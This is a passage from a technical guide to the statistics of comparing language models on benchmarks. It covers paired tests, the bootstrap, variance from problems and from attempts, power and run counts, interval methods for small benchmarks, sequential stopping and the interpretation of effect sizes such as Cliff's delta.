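| Fisher's exact | Pass or fail, unpaired | All attempts are independent | Many attempts at one problem | 0.36 |
| Mann-Whitney U | Graded, unpaired | All results are independent | Scores of whole runs, for the fixed-benchmark target | 0.33 |
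| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Graded, paired | Problems are independent; with no real effect, differences are symmetric around zero | One average per model per problem | 0.06 |
| McNemar's | Pass or fail, paired | Problems are independent; with no real effect, disagreements favour either model equally often | Only one attempt per model per problem | 0.08 |
| Paired bootstrap | Any scores, paired | Problems are independent and reasonably numerous | One average per model per problem | 0.06 |

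With one attempt per problem, all non-zero differences are the same size, so the Wilcoxon test ranks them equally and becomes an approximate McNemar's test. With several attempts per problem, applying McNemar's test to every pair of attempts would repeat the mistake of pooling, and the p-value would be too small for conclusions about new problems.

The paired bootstrap avoids this. The evaluator first averages each model's attempts at each problem, then draws N problems at random with replacement, keeping both models' averages together, and calculates the gap between the models. Repeating the draw thousands of times gives an interval. The two-level bootstrap that Zhou and colleagues used also redraws the attempts, which counts some of the random variation between attempts twice because the averages already include it. The effect was small in their simulations for single scores, where redrawing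 only the problems gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 93.5% to 94.8% of the time.

The Wilcoxon test also accepts averages, and Ortin's protocol uses it by default for paired results, but it can favour the model with the lower average score. Suppose two models each make five attempts at 100 problems. A passes one more attempt than B on 60 problems. On another 15, B passes all five attempts and A passes none. They tie on the rest. B's average is 3 points higher, but the Wilcoxon test favours A, with a p-value of about 0.02, because the ranks of A's 60 small wins add up to more than those of B's 15 large ones. A paired bootstrap would slightly favour B, but not significantly. Benchmark claims are normally about average scores, so the bootstrap suits them better.

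*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes another option, the sign-flip permutation test, in a software library for comparing models. The test randomly swaps the two models' results on each problem and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. In the benchmark of five problems, the models differ on only two, so there are four possible patterns of swaps on those two. Two of the four give a gap as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.5. The paired effect size for the same data was 1, the largest possible, which shows why an effect size needs a measure of uncertainty beside it.

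Every paired method needs each model's result on each problem. Chandrahas had only total scores for nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and so had to use an unpaired test.

Evaluators can also overcorrect for repeated use of the same problems. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), several models answered the same prompts, and the design effect for the overall rate was 5.9. Applying that factor to a comparison between models would widen an interval that the shared prompts should make narrower. The right correction uses the intraclass correlation of the differences, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*.

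### How much noise remains after pairing

If each model makes R attempts at each of N problems, Miller's formula for the paired gap becomes

variance of the gap = (b_diff + (w_A + w_B)/R)/N

Here w_A and w_B are the two models' within-problem variances. The between-problem part, b_diff, is the variance across problems of the difference between the models' chances of success. It is zero if that difference is the same on every problem.

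Wang (December 2025, revised March 2026) measured these quantities for real models using the all-pairs method, which calculates the paired variance for every pair of models on a benchmark and separates its two parts when there are several attempts per problem. Some leaderboards instead compare every model with a single baseline, which can mislead. Two nearly identical models may both differ greatly from the baseline, so their error bars look wide even though the difference between the two can be measured precisely.

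As with a single score, estimating b_diff requires subtracting the part that comes from luck. When Wang drew five answers per question from a much larger set of MATH500 results and skipped the subtraction, the estimate was typically wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

With one attempt per problem, the paired variance turned out to be roughly p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This is also the variance of one model's result, so the gap has about the same standard error as a single score. An unpaired comparison would have twice the variance, so this estimate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. Readers can use it to calculate the standard error without the problem-level results. For two models near 60% on 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a published gap would need to exceed about 4.3 points to be significant.

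The rule describes typical pairs of models with similar scores. In the 500-problem example it predicts about 120 disagreements, but the invented models have only 65. Kübler and colleagues' compressed models also disagree with their originals far less often than the rule implies. The rule therefore overstates the noise for closely related models, where a direct paired analysis helps most.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both language models have the same chance, u, of solving a given problem. Across problems, u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most values close to 0 or 1. Each attempt has a variance of u(1 − u), so the difference between two independent attempts, one by each model, has twice that variance, which averages to exactly p(1 − p) over the distribution. In this model, all the noise that remains after pairing comes from randomness in the attempts.

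Real models differ somewhat in which problems are hard for them, so b_diff is not zero. But Wang found that at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the within-problem part was usually larger. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training methods that started from the same saved model. The standard error from the choice of problems was only about a sixth of that from luck. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score for the gap from 1.7 to 3.5, close to the formula's prediction for five attempts. The unpaired analysis of the same data showed no meaningful difference.

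For HumanEval, with its 164 problems, Wang gives the approximate gap that two models near 50% accuracy need for a p-value below 0.05:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

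In the simple model, half of the unpaired variance comes from luck and half from shared difficulty. Averaging removes the variance from luck and pairing removes the variance from shared difficulty, so either method alone reduces the gap needed for significance by the same amount. Using both leaves only the variance from differences in which problems are hard for each AI model. The last column gives observed gaps that would just reach significance. The true gap would have to be larger for the test to reach significance reliably.

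### Exceptions and limits

The balance between the two parts depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, luck dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of problems dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang lists other exceptions:

- On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to random guessing have more paired noise than the rule predicts, because their right answers are mostly luck and do not fall on the same questions.
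- Two results from SWE-Fixer, a software repair system, were outliers on SWE-bench Verified because a fixed filter produced one from the other, with no new attempt by the model.
- Some Llama results varied less between attempts than expected, probably because of faulty settings, and so had a larger between-problem part.

All of Wang's data are pass-or-fail results, and the analysis does not adjust for groups of related problems.

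Averaging many attempts also changes what a comparison measures. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of being right on every true/false question and B has a 90% chance. If each model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, both approach 100%, and B's advantage disappears. In another of Wang's examples, A solves every problem 10% of the time, while B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B has the better average, 50% against 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, A will solve every problem after enough attempts, while B will stay at 50%. The average is the right measure for a user who takes the first answer, but not for one who can check many answers.

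### Why repetition helps comparisons more than single scores

Zhou and colleagues found that repeated attempts have only a small benefit for single scores, but Wang recommends them for most controlled experiments because they can make a comparison several times more sensitive. The difference probably arises because pairing results by problem removes most of the variance between problems, so random variation between attempts, which repetition can average out, makes up more of what remains.

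This is an inference, since neither paper tests it directly. The papers also used different benchmarks and temperatures. Zhou and colleagues ran LeetCode problems at a temperature of 0.3, while Wang's finding mainly concerns temperatures of 0.7 and above.

Zhou and colleagues' published figures allow a rough check on one benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.3 points higher than QwQ-Plus and came out ahead in 98.9% of the redrawn benchmarks. Under a normal distribution, that puts the gap at 2.3 standard errors, so the standard error was about 3.6 points. Squaring this and multiplying by the 99 problems gives a variance of about 0.13 per problem. Luck in the five attempts accounts for about 0.044 of that, after allowing for the bootstrap's double counting. The remaining 0.086 or so is b_diff, the between-problem part. Without pairing, that part would be 0.231, the sum of the two models' own values.

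With a single attempt each, the within-problem variances add up to 0.121. The most that repetition could reduce the variance of the paired gap is therefore a factor of 1 + 0.121/0.086, or 2.4, compared with 1.5 for an unpaired gap. The same calculation for the other two neighbouring pairs that the researchers could separate gives:

| Pair | Largest reduction, unpaired | Largest reduction, paired |
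|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Turbo | 1.1 | 1.5 |

For these three model pairs, pairing by problem removed roughly 60% to 80% of the between-problem variance, and repetition could then narrow the interval by 17% to 35%. This supports the explanation, although the gain is much smaller than Wang found on MATH500, probably in part because of the low temperature. Three pairs are too few to generalise from, and they are the neighbours with the clearest gaps.

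Zhou and colleagues have released every pass-or-fail result, so anyone could replace this estimate with a direct one. For each pair of the 16 models, an analyst would calculate b_diff from the problem-by-problem averages, subtract the part due to luck, and compare it with the sum of the two models' between-problem variances. If b_diff were nearly as large as that sum for most pairs, the explanation would be wrong. The analyst could also recalculate each paired interval using one to five attempts per problem and check whether it narrows as the formula predicts.

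That would resolve the question only for short programming answers at a temperature of 0.3. The 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected could extend the test to agents. Because they cover two temperature settings, they could also show how the benefit of repetition changes with temperature.

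## How many runs and how many problems are needed

More runs give a more precise comparison of two models on the problems already in a benchmark, but beyond a certain point, only adding problems can reduce the uncertainty about how the models compare on new ones.

### Runs for a fixed benchmark

Suppose two models' run scores each have a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator makes n runs of each. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true gap of Δ with 80% power at the 0.05 level, Δ must be at least 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and another 0.84 make the observed gap large enough 80% of the time. Solving for n gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

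n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

In their agent experiments, the median σ was 1.5 points. Detecting a 1-point gap then takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5)² = 35.3, or 36 runs per model after rounding up. A 2-point gap takes 9, because doubling the gap divides the number of runs by four. Their table also covers the lowest and highest standard deviations they observed:

| Gap to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
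|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

The smallest entries are too optimistic because the formula assumes σ is known. With two runs per model and σ estimated from those same runs, a t-test would detect a 5-point gap about 45% of the time, not 80%. A single run per model gives no estimate of σ.

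In practice, intervals narrow at about the rate the formula implies. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models' reasoning scores are, found that the median width of a model's 95% interval was about 5 points after three runs, 3.2 after ten and 1.9 after 30. Tripling the runs from ten to 30 divided the width by about 1.7, which is close to √3.

### The limit that the problems set

Here σ measures how much a score changes when a model repeats the same 500 problems, so the 36 runs apply only to the fixed-benchmark target. For new problems, the calculation must also include b_diff, the between-problem part of the variance of the gap. With R runs per model and N problems, Miller's formula for the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is

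Δ = 2.8 × √((b_diff + (w_A + w_B)/R)/N)

A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 problems implies a within-problem variance of about 0.11 for each model (500 × 0.015²). Bjarnason and colleagues do not report b_diff. Wang's figures for HumanEval imply values of about 0.02 to 0.07, and one pair of models in the LeetCode data had about 0.09. With a value of 0.05, the smallest detectable gaps are:

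| Runs per model | These 500 problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

With 500 problems, the evaluator in this example cannot reliably detect a gap below 2.8 points, however many runs they make. The smallest reliably detectable gap would be 1.8 points if b_diff were 0.02 and 3.8 points if it were 0.09. For two models as closely related as those in Wang's comparison of training methods, it would be about 1 point.

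To detect a 1-point gap on new problems when b_diff is 0.05, an evaluator would need about 5,700 problems with ten runs per model, or about 3,900 with unlimited runs.

Repeating questions can't reduce the smallest detectable gap below a certain limit, and that limit is much higher for small benchmarks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, with b_diff corrected to 1/12, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points, but more attempts cannot reduce it below 5.7.

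Evaluators can calculate these limits from real results. *MedHELM* (2025) does so for 12 medical benchmarks, averaging over pairs of nine models, and finds that the smallest detectable gap ranges from 0.8 to 8.7 points. The paper cites these values as evidence that the differences it found are significant. But they only show how small a gap each benchmark could detect, while the significance of a particular gap depends on its size and standard error.

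### What low power does to published results

When a study has low power, even the differences it finds are unreliable. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Dallas Card and colleagues presented evidence that such studies were widespread in language processing research. They warned that statistically significant improvements found in small samples are likely to exaggerate the true effect or reverse its direction.

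For example, suppose σ is 1.5 points, as in the agent figures, and model A is truly 1 point better than model B. If the evaluator runs each model once, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, so only an observed gap above about 4.2 points, in either direction, is significant. About 8% of such studies would find a gap that large. All of these results would exaggerate the size of the true gap at least fourfold, and about one in ten would favour the wrong model.

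More recent work finds the same weakness in evaluations of large models. Wang concludes that leading benchmarks often have low power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines whether each of eight sets of safety tests could detect a halving of the rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test. With a starting rate of 8%, half of the sets had enough power.

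According to the paper, a test set that is too small to compare two models can still put a useful upper limit on how often one model fails. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to 400 randomly chosen prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below about 0.75%.

### A thousand runs of an agent

Arcuri and Briand recommended 1,000 runs for comparing two techniques on a single program. That number is reasonable for their purpose. If both techniques succeed about half the time, 1,000 runs of each can detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in their success rates on that program.

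A benchmark score averages over many problems, so each problem needs far fewer runs. In the example with 500 problems, going from 36 runs to 1,000 lowers the smallest detectable gap on new problems from 3.0 to 2.8 points.

For agents, the extra runs would also take a lot of computation. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, a thousand runs of one agent on 500 problems would use about 213 billion tokens. The researchers ran 40,000 of their attempts on their own A100 processors, which took about 3,500 processor-hours. At that speed, the thousand runs would occupy eight processors for more than seven months.

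Short answers use far fewer tokens than agent attempts. In Ortin's HumanEval demonstration, Qwen-Coder generated about 240 tokens per attempt. A thousand runs of that benchmark would take about 39 million tokens, roughly as many as 90 of the agent attempts. At the other extreme, Pilditch notes in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. A thousand attempts at one such task would cost more than $100,000.

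### Dividing a budget between problems and attempts

If an evaluator can also write new problems, the best number of attempts depends on what each costs. Suppose a new problem costs c_p to write and check, and one attempt costs c_g. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c_p + R × c_g) problems with R attempts each. Substituting this N into the variance of a score, (b + w/R)/N, gives

variance = (b + w/R) × (c_p + R × c_g)/B

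After multiplying out, only two terms depend on R: b × c_g × R, which grows with R, and w × c_p/R, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the formula of Zhou and colleagues:

R* = √((w × c_p)/(b × c_g))

In their data, the median ratio of w to b was 0.34. If a problem costs $100 and an attempt costs $1, R* = √(0.34 × 100) = 5.8, or about six attempts. A budget of $10,600 then pays for 100 problems with six attempts each. The exact number of attempts matters little, because spending the same budget on 104 problems with one attempt each would make the interval only about 10% wider, and spending it on 81 problems with 30 attempts each would make it about 9% wider.

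In a paired comparison, b_diff replaces b and the evaluator pays for attempts by both models. For the two agents in the earlier example, the same prices would give

R* = √((0.225 × 100)/(0.05 × 2)) = 15

attempts per model. If each attempt cost $10, the best number would be about five.

In the formula, c_p is zero when problems already exist and cost nothing to add, so the evaluator should attempt every available problem once before repeating any. Any remaining budget can only go toward more runs. Zhou and colleagues describe R* as illustrative, because real costs vary between problems and models. They also recommend two or three runs even when R* is lower, so that the evaluator can estimate w and b.

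### Intervals for small benchmarks and extreme scores

The calculations so far assume that an average score is approximately normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, and Miller bases the standard error of a benchmark score on it. The resulting interval for a pass rate p, usually called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

It works badly when N is small or p is near 0% or 100%, and it has no width if a model solves every problem.

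The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. The Bayesian interval covers the middle 95% of the pass rate's posterior distribution, which is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) after S passes and F failures if the prior makes every pass rate equally plausible.

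For a benchmark of 30 problems with one attempt each, the four methods give:

| Method | 29 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 82.8% to 99.9% | 88.4% to 100% |

The lower limit of 90.2% is a more serious error than the impossible upper limit of 103.1%, because it looks plausible and is about 7 points too high.

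These errors are common when the true pass rate is close to 100%. A model with a true pass rate of 97% will solve all 30 problems about 40% of the time, and the Wald interval will then miss the true value. Overall, the Wald interval contains the true value about 60% of the time, compared with about 94% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems). Even with 100 problems, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly on small benchmarks, partly because if a model passes all 30 problems, resampling its results can never produce a failure. The coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed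 close to the stated levels, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. This guarantees correct coverage on average. When they repeated the experiments with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the Wald intervals. The Wilson interval assumes no prior, so its good results are stronger evidence than the Bayesian interval's.

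For a single model with one attempt per problem, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. To compare two models on separate problems, they draw several thousand pairs of pass rates from the two Beta distributions and take the middle 95% of the differences. When both models attempt the same problems, they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two sets of results. They provide code for each case.

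Miller argues that the normal approximation works for any score with finite variance, including partial credit, as long as there are many questions. It also extends to paired differences and groups of related questions, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions. For 2,900 correct out of 3,000, the Wald and Wilson intervals both run from 96.0% to 97.3%.

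The disagreement therefore concerns benchmarks of up to a few hundred problems, and larger ones when a model passes or fails very few problems. If a model fails five of 500 problems, the Wald interval for its failure rate is 0.1% to 1.9%, while the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 2.3%. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, there is little reason to use the Wald interval for single pass-or-fail attempts.

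### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Ortin's rule of adding runs until the interval is narrow enough can reduce the interval's coverage below 95%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only when the sample size is chosen beforehand.

The worst rule for choosing the number of runs is to stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. Checking at five equally spaced points raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. With unlimited checks, two equally good models will eventually show a significant difference.

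Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is much safer, because the decision does not depend on which model is ahead. If run scores are roughly normal, their average varies independently of their estimated spread, so this rule does not bias the average up or down. However, stopping is more likely when the estimated spread happens to be too small, which makes the final interval slightly too narrow.

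Ortin's minimum of 30 runs limits this effect. In the HumanEval demonstration, Gemini met the target at the first check. Qwen-Coder stopped after 67 runs, close to the 64 runs required by its final standard deviation. The loss of coverage was therefore probably small, though Ortin did not measure it.

Other tests of adaptive stopping do not isolate the effect either. *CELEUS* (2026) reports that intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, instead of the intended 5%. But the paper attributes this to Cer-Eval using the same results both to group the problems and to calculate the interval.

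Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested a Bayesian tool that stops an evaluation once the interval around the score is narrow enough. It would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% in nine evaluations, and changed the scores by an average of only 0.6 points. But in a separate simulation, the tool's 94% intervals for pass-or-fail results contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the statistical model's calibration in small samples, not to the stopping rule. Bayesian conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule if the model and prior are right, but this does not guarantee that the intervals contain the true value as often as stated.

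Evaluators who want to check results continuously can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with 95% probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version that divides the permitted 5% error among all possible checks. The first check gets about 3%, the second 0.8%, and check n gets 6 × 5%/(π²n²), so that the total never exceeds 5%. If δ_n is the share for check n, the margin of error is

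√(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n))

After 500 independent attempts, this margin is ±12.9 points, compared with ±4.4 for an ordinary interval around 50%. Reducing it to ±4.4 would take about 5,600 attempts.

*CELEUS* reduces the number of questions needed by starting with a smaller model's predictions and concentrating on questions where they are likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it needed a median of 3,242 questions to produce an interval 5 points wide, while a standard confidence sequence needed 8,144. An ordinary confidence interval of that width needs at most about 1,540 questions if the evaluator fixes the number in advance.

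*AdapBench* (2026), a tool for testing software speed, uses a confidence sequence to stop clear cases early. If a test reaches its full length without a decision, the tool switches to an ordinary bootstrap interval to recover some of the power lost by using the confidence sequence. The switch gives each test two chances of a false alarm.

An evaluator who can wait can avoid most of these difficulties. A pilot of about ten runs gives a rough estimate of σ, which is enough to choose the total number of runs. The evaluator then completes all the runs before calculating the final interval.

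## What standardised effect sizes say about models

A confidence interval shows how precisely an evaluator has measured the gap between two models, but not whether the gap is big enough to matter. Software engineering guidelines use a standardised effect size, often Cliff's delta, to judge whether it matters. Researchers usually label a delta negligible below 0.147, small from 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474. For language models, the label depends heavily on whether the evaluator compares single attempts or whole runs.

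### Attempts and runs give opposite answers

Suppose model A passes a proportion p_A of its attempts and model B passes p_B. If someone picks one attempt of each at random, A wins only when A passes and B fails, which has probability p_A(1 − p_B). B wins with probability p_B(1 − p_A). Cliff's delta is the difference between the two:

delta = p_A(1 − p_B) − p_B(1 − p_A) = p_A − p_B

The terms in p_A × p_B cancel, so delta is the difference in pass rates. Since delta equals 2 × A12 − 1, A12 is 0.5 + (p_A − p_B)/2.

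By the usual thresholds, any gap below 14.7 percentage points is therefore negligible, and a gap of at least 47.4 points is large. If model B passes 86% of its attempts, even a perfect model would have only a negligible advantage over it. Delta is small because most pairs of attempts are ties, in which both models pass or both fail.

Ties are much rarer between the scores of whole runs. Suppose both models' run scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the averages are d points apart. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of s√2, so

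A12 = Φ(d/(s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. For a 2-point gap and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the 60,000-attempt agent experiment, A12 is Φ(0.94), or 0.83. The delta is 0.65, which counts as large. Over single attempts, the same gap has a delta of 0.02.

If the evaluator quadruples the benchmark's length by adding independent problems of the same kind, s halves and A12 rises to 0.97, although the models and the gap between them are unchanged. With enough problems, even a trivial gap would bring A12 close to 1.

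In Ortin's HumanEval results, Gemini passed 93.35% of its attempts and Qwen-Coder 82.38%. Delta over attempts is therefore 0.11, a negligible effect. Ortin calculated delta over runs and got 1.0, the highest possible value, because every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen-Coder run. Run-level delta is a poor measure of the gap's size. With the same standard deviations, a gap half as large (5.5 points) would still have given a delta of 0.98.

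The invented benchmark of five problems, where A averaged 55% and B 40%, gives four different values:

| Unit of comparison | Effect size | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts per model | Delta 0.15 | Small |
| 5 problem averages per model, unpaired | Delta 0.20 | Small |
| 4 run scores per model | Delta 0.56 | Large |
| 5 differences, one per problem | Rank-biserial correlation 1 | Large |

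The run-level A12 is useful in practice because it measures how often the better model would come out ahead if each model were run once. With an A12 of 0.83, a leaderboard based on single runs would put the two models in the wrong order about one time in six. But this value reflects the noise in the benchmark as much as the models. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, draw a similar distinction between standardised differences that measure magnitude and those that compare a signal with its noise.

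The same problem affects Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Psychologists call a value of 0.8 large, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values above 30 over three runs per condition. The paper warns against reading these as ordinary effect sizes, because the runs differed only through variation on the server.

Having few runs also makes it hard to put a confidence interval around delta. When two groups of results do not overlap, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Kitchenham and Madeyski describe a comparison of seven software teams where this happened, in the supplement to *Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample Size Software Engineering Experiments*. A fallback method gave an interval from −0.05 to 1, which includes zero. When they altered one score so that two teams tied, delta fell from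 1 to 0.92, but the interval became 0.31 to 0.99, so the weaker result looked significant. This contradiction arises only with eight or fewer observations, which is all that evaluators have when they run each of two models three or four times.

### Where the thresholds came from

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who applied them to differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. According to Kitchenham and Madeyski, Cohen based these values on differences found in psychological studies.

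Vargha and Delaney (2000) introduced A12 in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* as a measure for any results that can be ranked. It generalised an index that McGraw and Wong proposed in 1992 for normal distributions. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, by Fiel Peres, lists A12 thresholds of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. These match Cohen's values converted with the formula above, taking s as 1. Rahlfs and Zimmermann (2019) make the same conversion in *Effect size measures and their benchmark values for quantifying benefit or risk* and get 0.113, 0.276 and 0.428 on the scale of Cliff's delta. Kitchenham and Madeyski got the same three numbers by simulating ten million results per group.

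Software engineers usually apply higher thresholds to delta. *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects* (2018), for example, takes them from work by Romano and colleagues. Meissel and Yao (2024) explain the derivation in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*. Cohen had also calculated that when two bell curves are half a standard deviation apart, 33% of the area they cover lies under only one of them. The derivation assumes that delta measures the same kind of non-overlap, so the threshold for a medium effect becomes 0.33.

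But the two quantities are different. Delta depends on how often one result beats another, and for those two curves it is 0.276. The usual thresholds actually correspond to differences of about 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90 standard deviations:

| Label | Cohen's d | Equivalent A12 | Equivalent delta | Usual delta threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.147 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
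| Large | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.474 |

A 13-point gap in pass rates is therefore small by A12 (0.565) and negligible by delta (0.13), although each number can be calculated from the other.

Even corrected thresholds would not suit language models, because typical effects in psychology have no bearing on how many extra bugs a model has to fix before the difference matters. Meissel and Yao call the thresholds rules of thumb and prefer comparison with earlier results in the same field. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) still applies the thresholds to models of different tiers, though it sensibly averages repeated scores within each test scenario first. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017) finds Cliff's delta among the three most common effect sizes in the field and points out that practical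 significance also depends on the practitioner's situation.

### Ratios near the ceiling

For pass-or-fail results, Arcuri and Briand recommend the odds ratio, which behaves very differently from delta when scores are high:

| Scores | Delta | Odds ratio | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 50% and 67% | 0.17 | 2.03 | 1.52 |
| 82.4% and 93.4% (Ortin) | 0.11 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
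| 98% and 99% | 0.01 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

The step from 98% to 99% adds only one success per 100 tasks but halves the number of failures. The best measure depends on what the user will do with the model:

- The difference in pass rates suits someone who pays for each failure. Over 10,000 tasks, the better model fails 100 fewer times, and if each failure takes $5 of staff time to fix, it saves $500.
- The ratio of error rates suits someone who needs many successes in a row. If an agent must complete a chain of independent steps, it has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps at 98% reliability and about 69 at 99%.
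- The odds ratio is mainly useful inside statistical models, for example to combine results from easy and hard tasks. Near the ceiling it is almost the same as the ratio of error rates, which is easier to explain.

A ratio can make a rare failure look more important than it is. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical research, therefore recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects. Ratios are also very uncertain when models rarely fail. If two models fail 10 and 5 of 500 separate problems, the odds ratio is 2.02, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 6.

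Another weakness of odds ratios is that they can shrink when an evaluator combines many problems. Suppose model B passes half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and model A has twice B's odds on every problem. A then passes the two halves 94.7% and 18.2% of the time, for an average of 56.5% against B's 50%. The odds ratio for these averages is only 1.3. Arcuri and Briand avoid this by analysing one program at a time.

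Rahlfs and Zimmermann also show how to convert pass-or-fail results to Cohen's scale by assuming that each result comes from a hidden, normally distributed score with a cut-off for passing. By this method, pass rates of 98% and 99% are 0.27 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a delta of 0.15 instead of 0.01. An evaluator who sees only passes and failures cannot check that assumption.

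### When a unit-free measure is useful

Arcuri and Briand wanted a standardised measure because programs under test differ so much in scale. Pass rates already share a scale, since a 5-point gain means five more problems solved per hundred on any benchmark, although five hard problems may be worth more than five easy ones.

The original argument for standardised effect sizes still applies when studies measure different things, such as code coverage on one benchmark and a quality score from 1 to 10 on another. It also applies to skewed results such as running times, though even there a ratio may be enough. In Arcuri and Briand's example, algorithm A needs 100 times as many inputs as B on one program and half as many on the other, which a reader can understand without a standard deviation.

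Caldwell and Vigotsky note that standardised measures help researchers combine studies and plan sample sizes, but depend on the spread of the results, which a study's design can change. They prefer raw units where possible and advise against default labels. A fall of 5 units in blood pressure, for instance, may be vital or trivial depending on the patient. They write about sport science, but the dependence on design is even stronger for run scores, because an evaluator can shrink the spread just by adding problems.

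### Choosing a margin in advance

The alternative to a standardised effect size is to report the difference in its original units with a confidence interval, and compare it with the smallest difference that would matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends giving the absolute effect first, then the relative effect if it helps, then the confidence interval for the difference, with the p-value only as support.

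The margin should come from the decision. Suppose a cheaper model saves 6 cents per task and each extra failure costs $2. The switch pays off as long as the pass rate falls by less than 0.06/2, or 3 points. With a margin of 3 points, an interval can lead to several conclusions:

| Interval for A minus B | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 points | A is better by enough to matter |
| 1 to 2.5 points | A is better, but not by enough to matter |
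| −2 to 2 points | The models are equivalent for this purpose |
| −1 to 7 points | Inconclusive |

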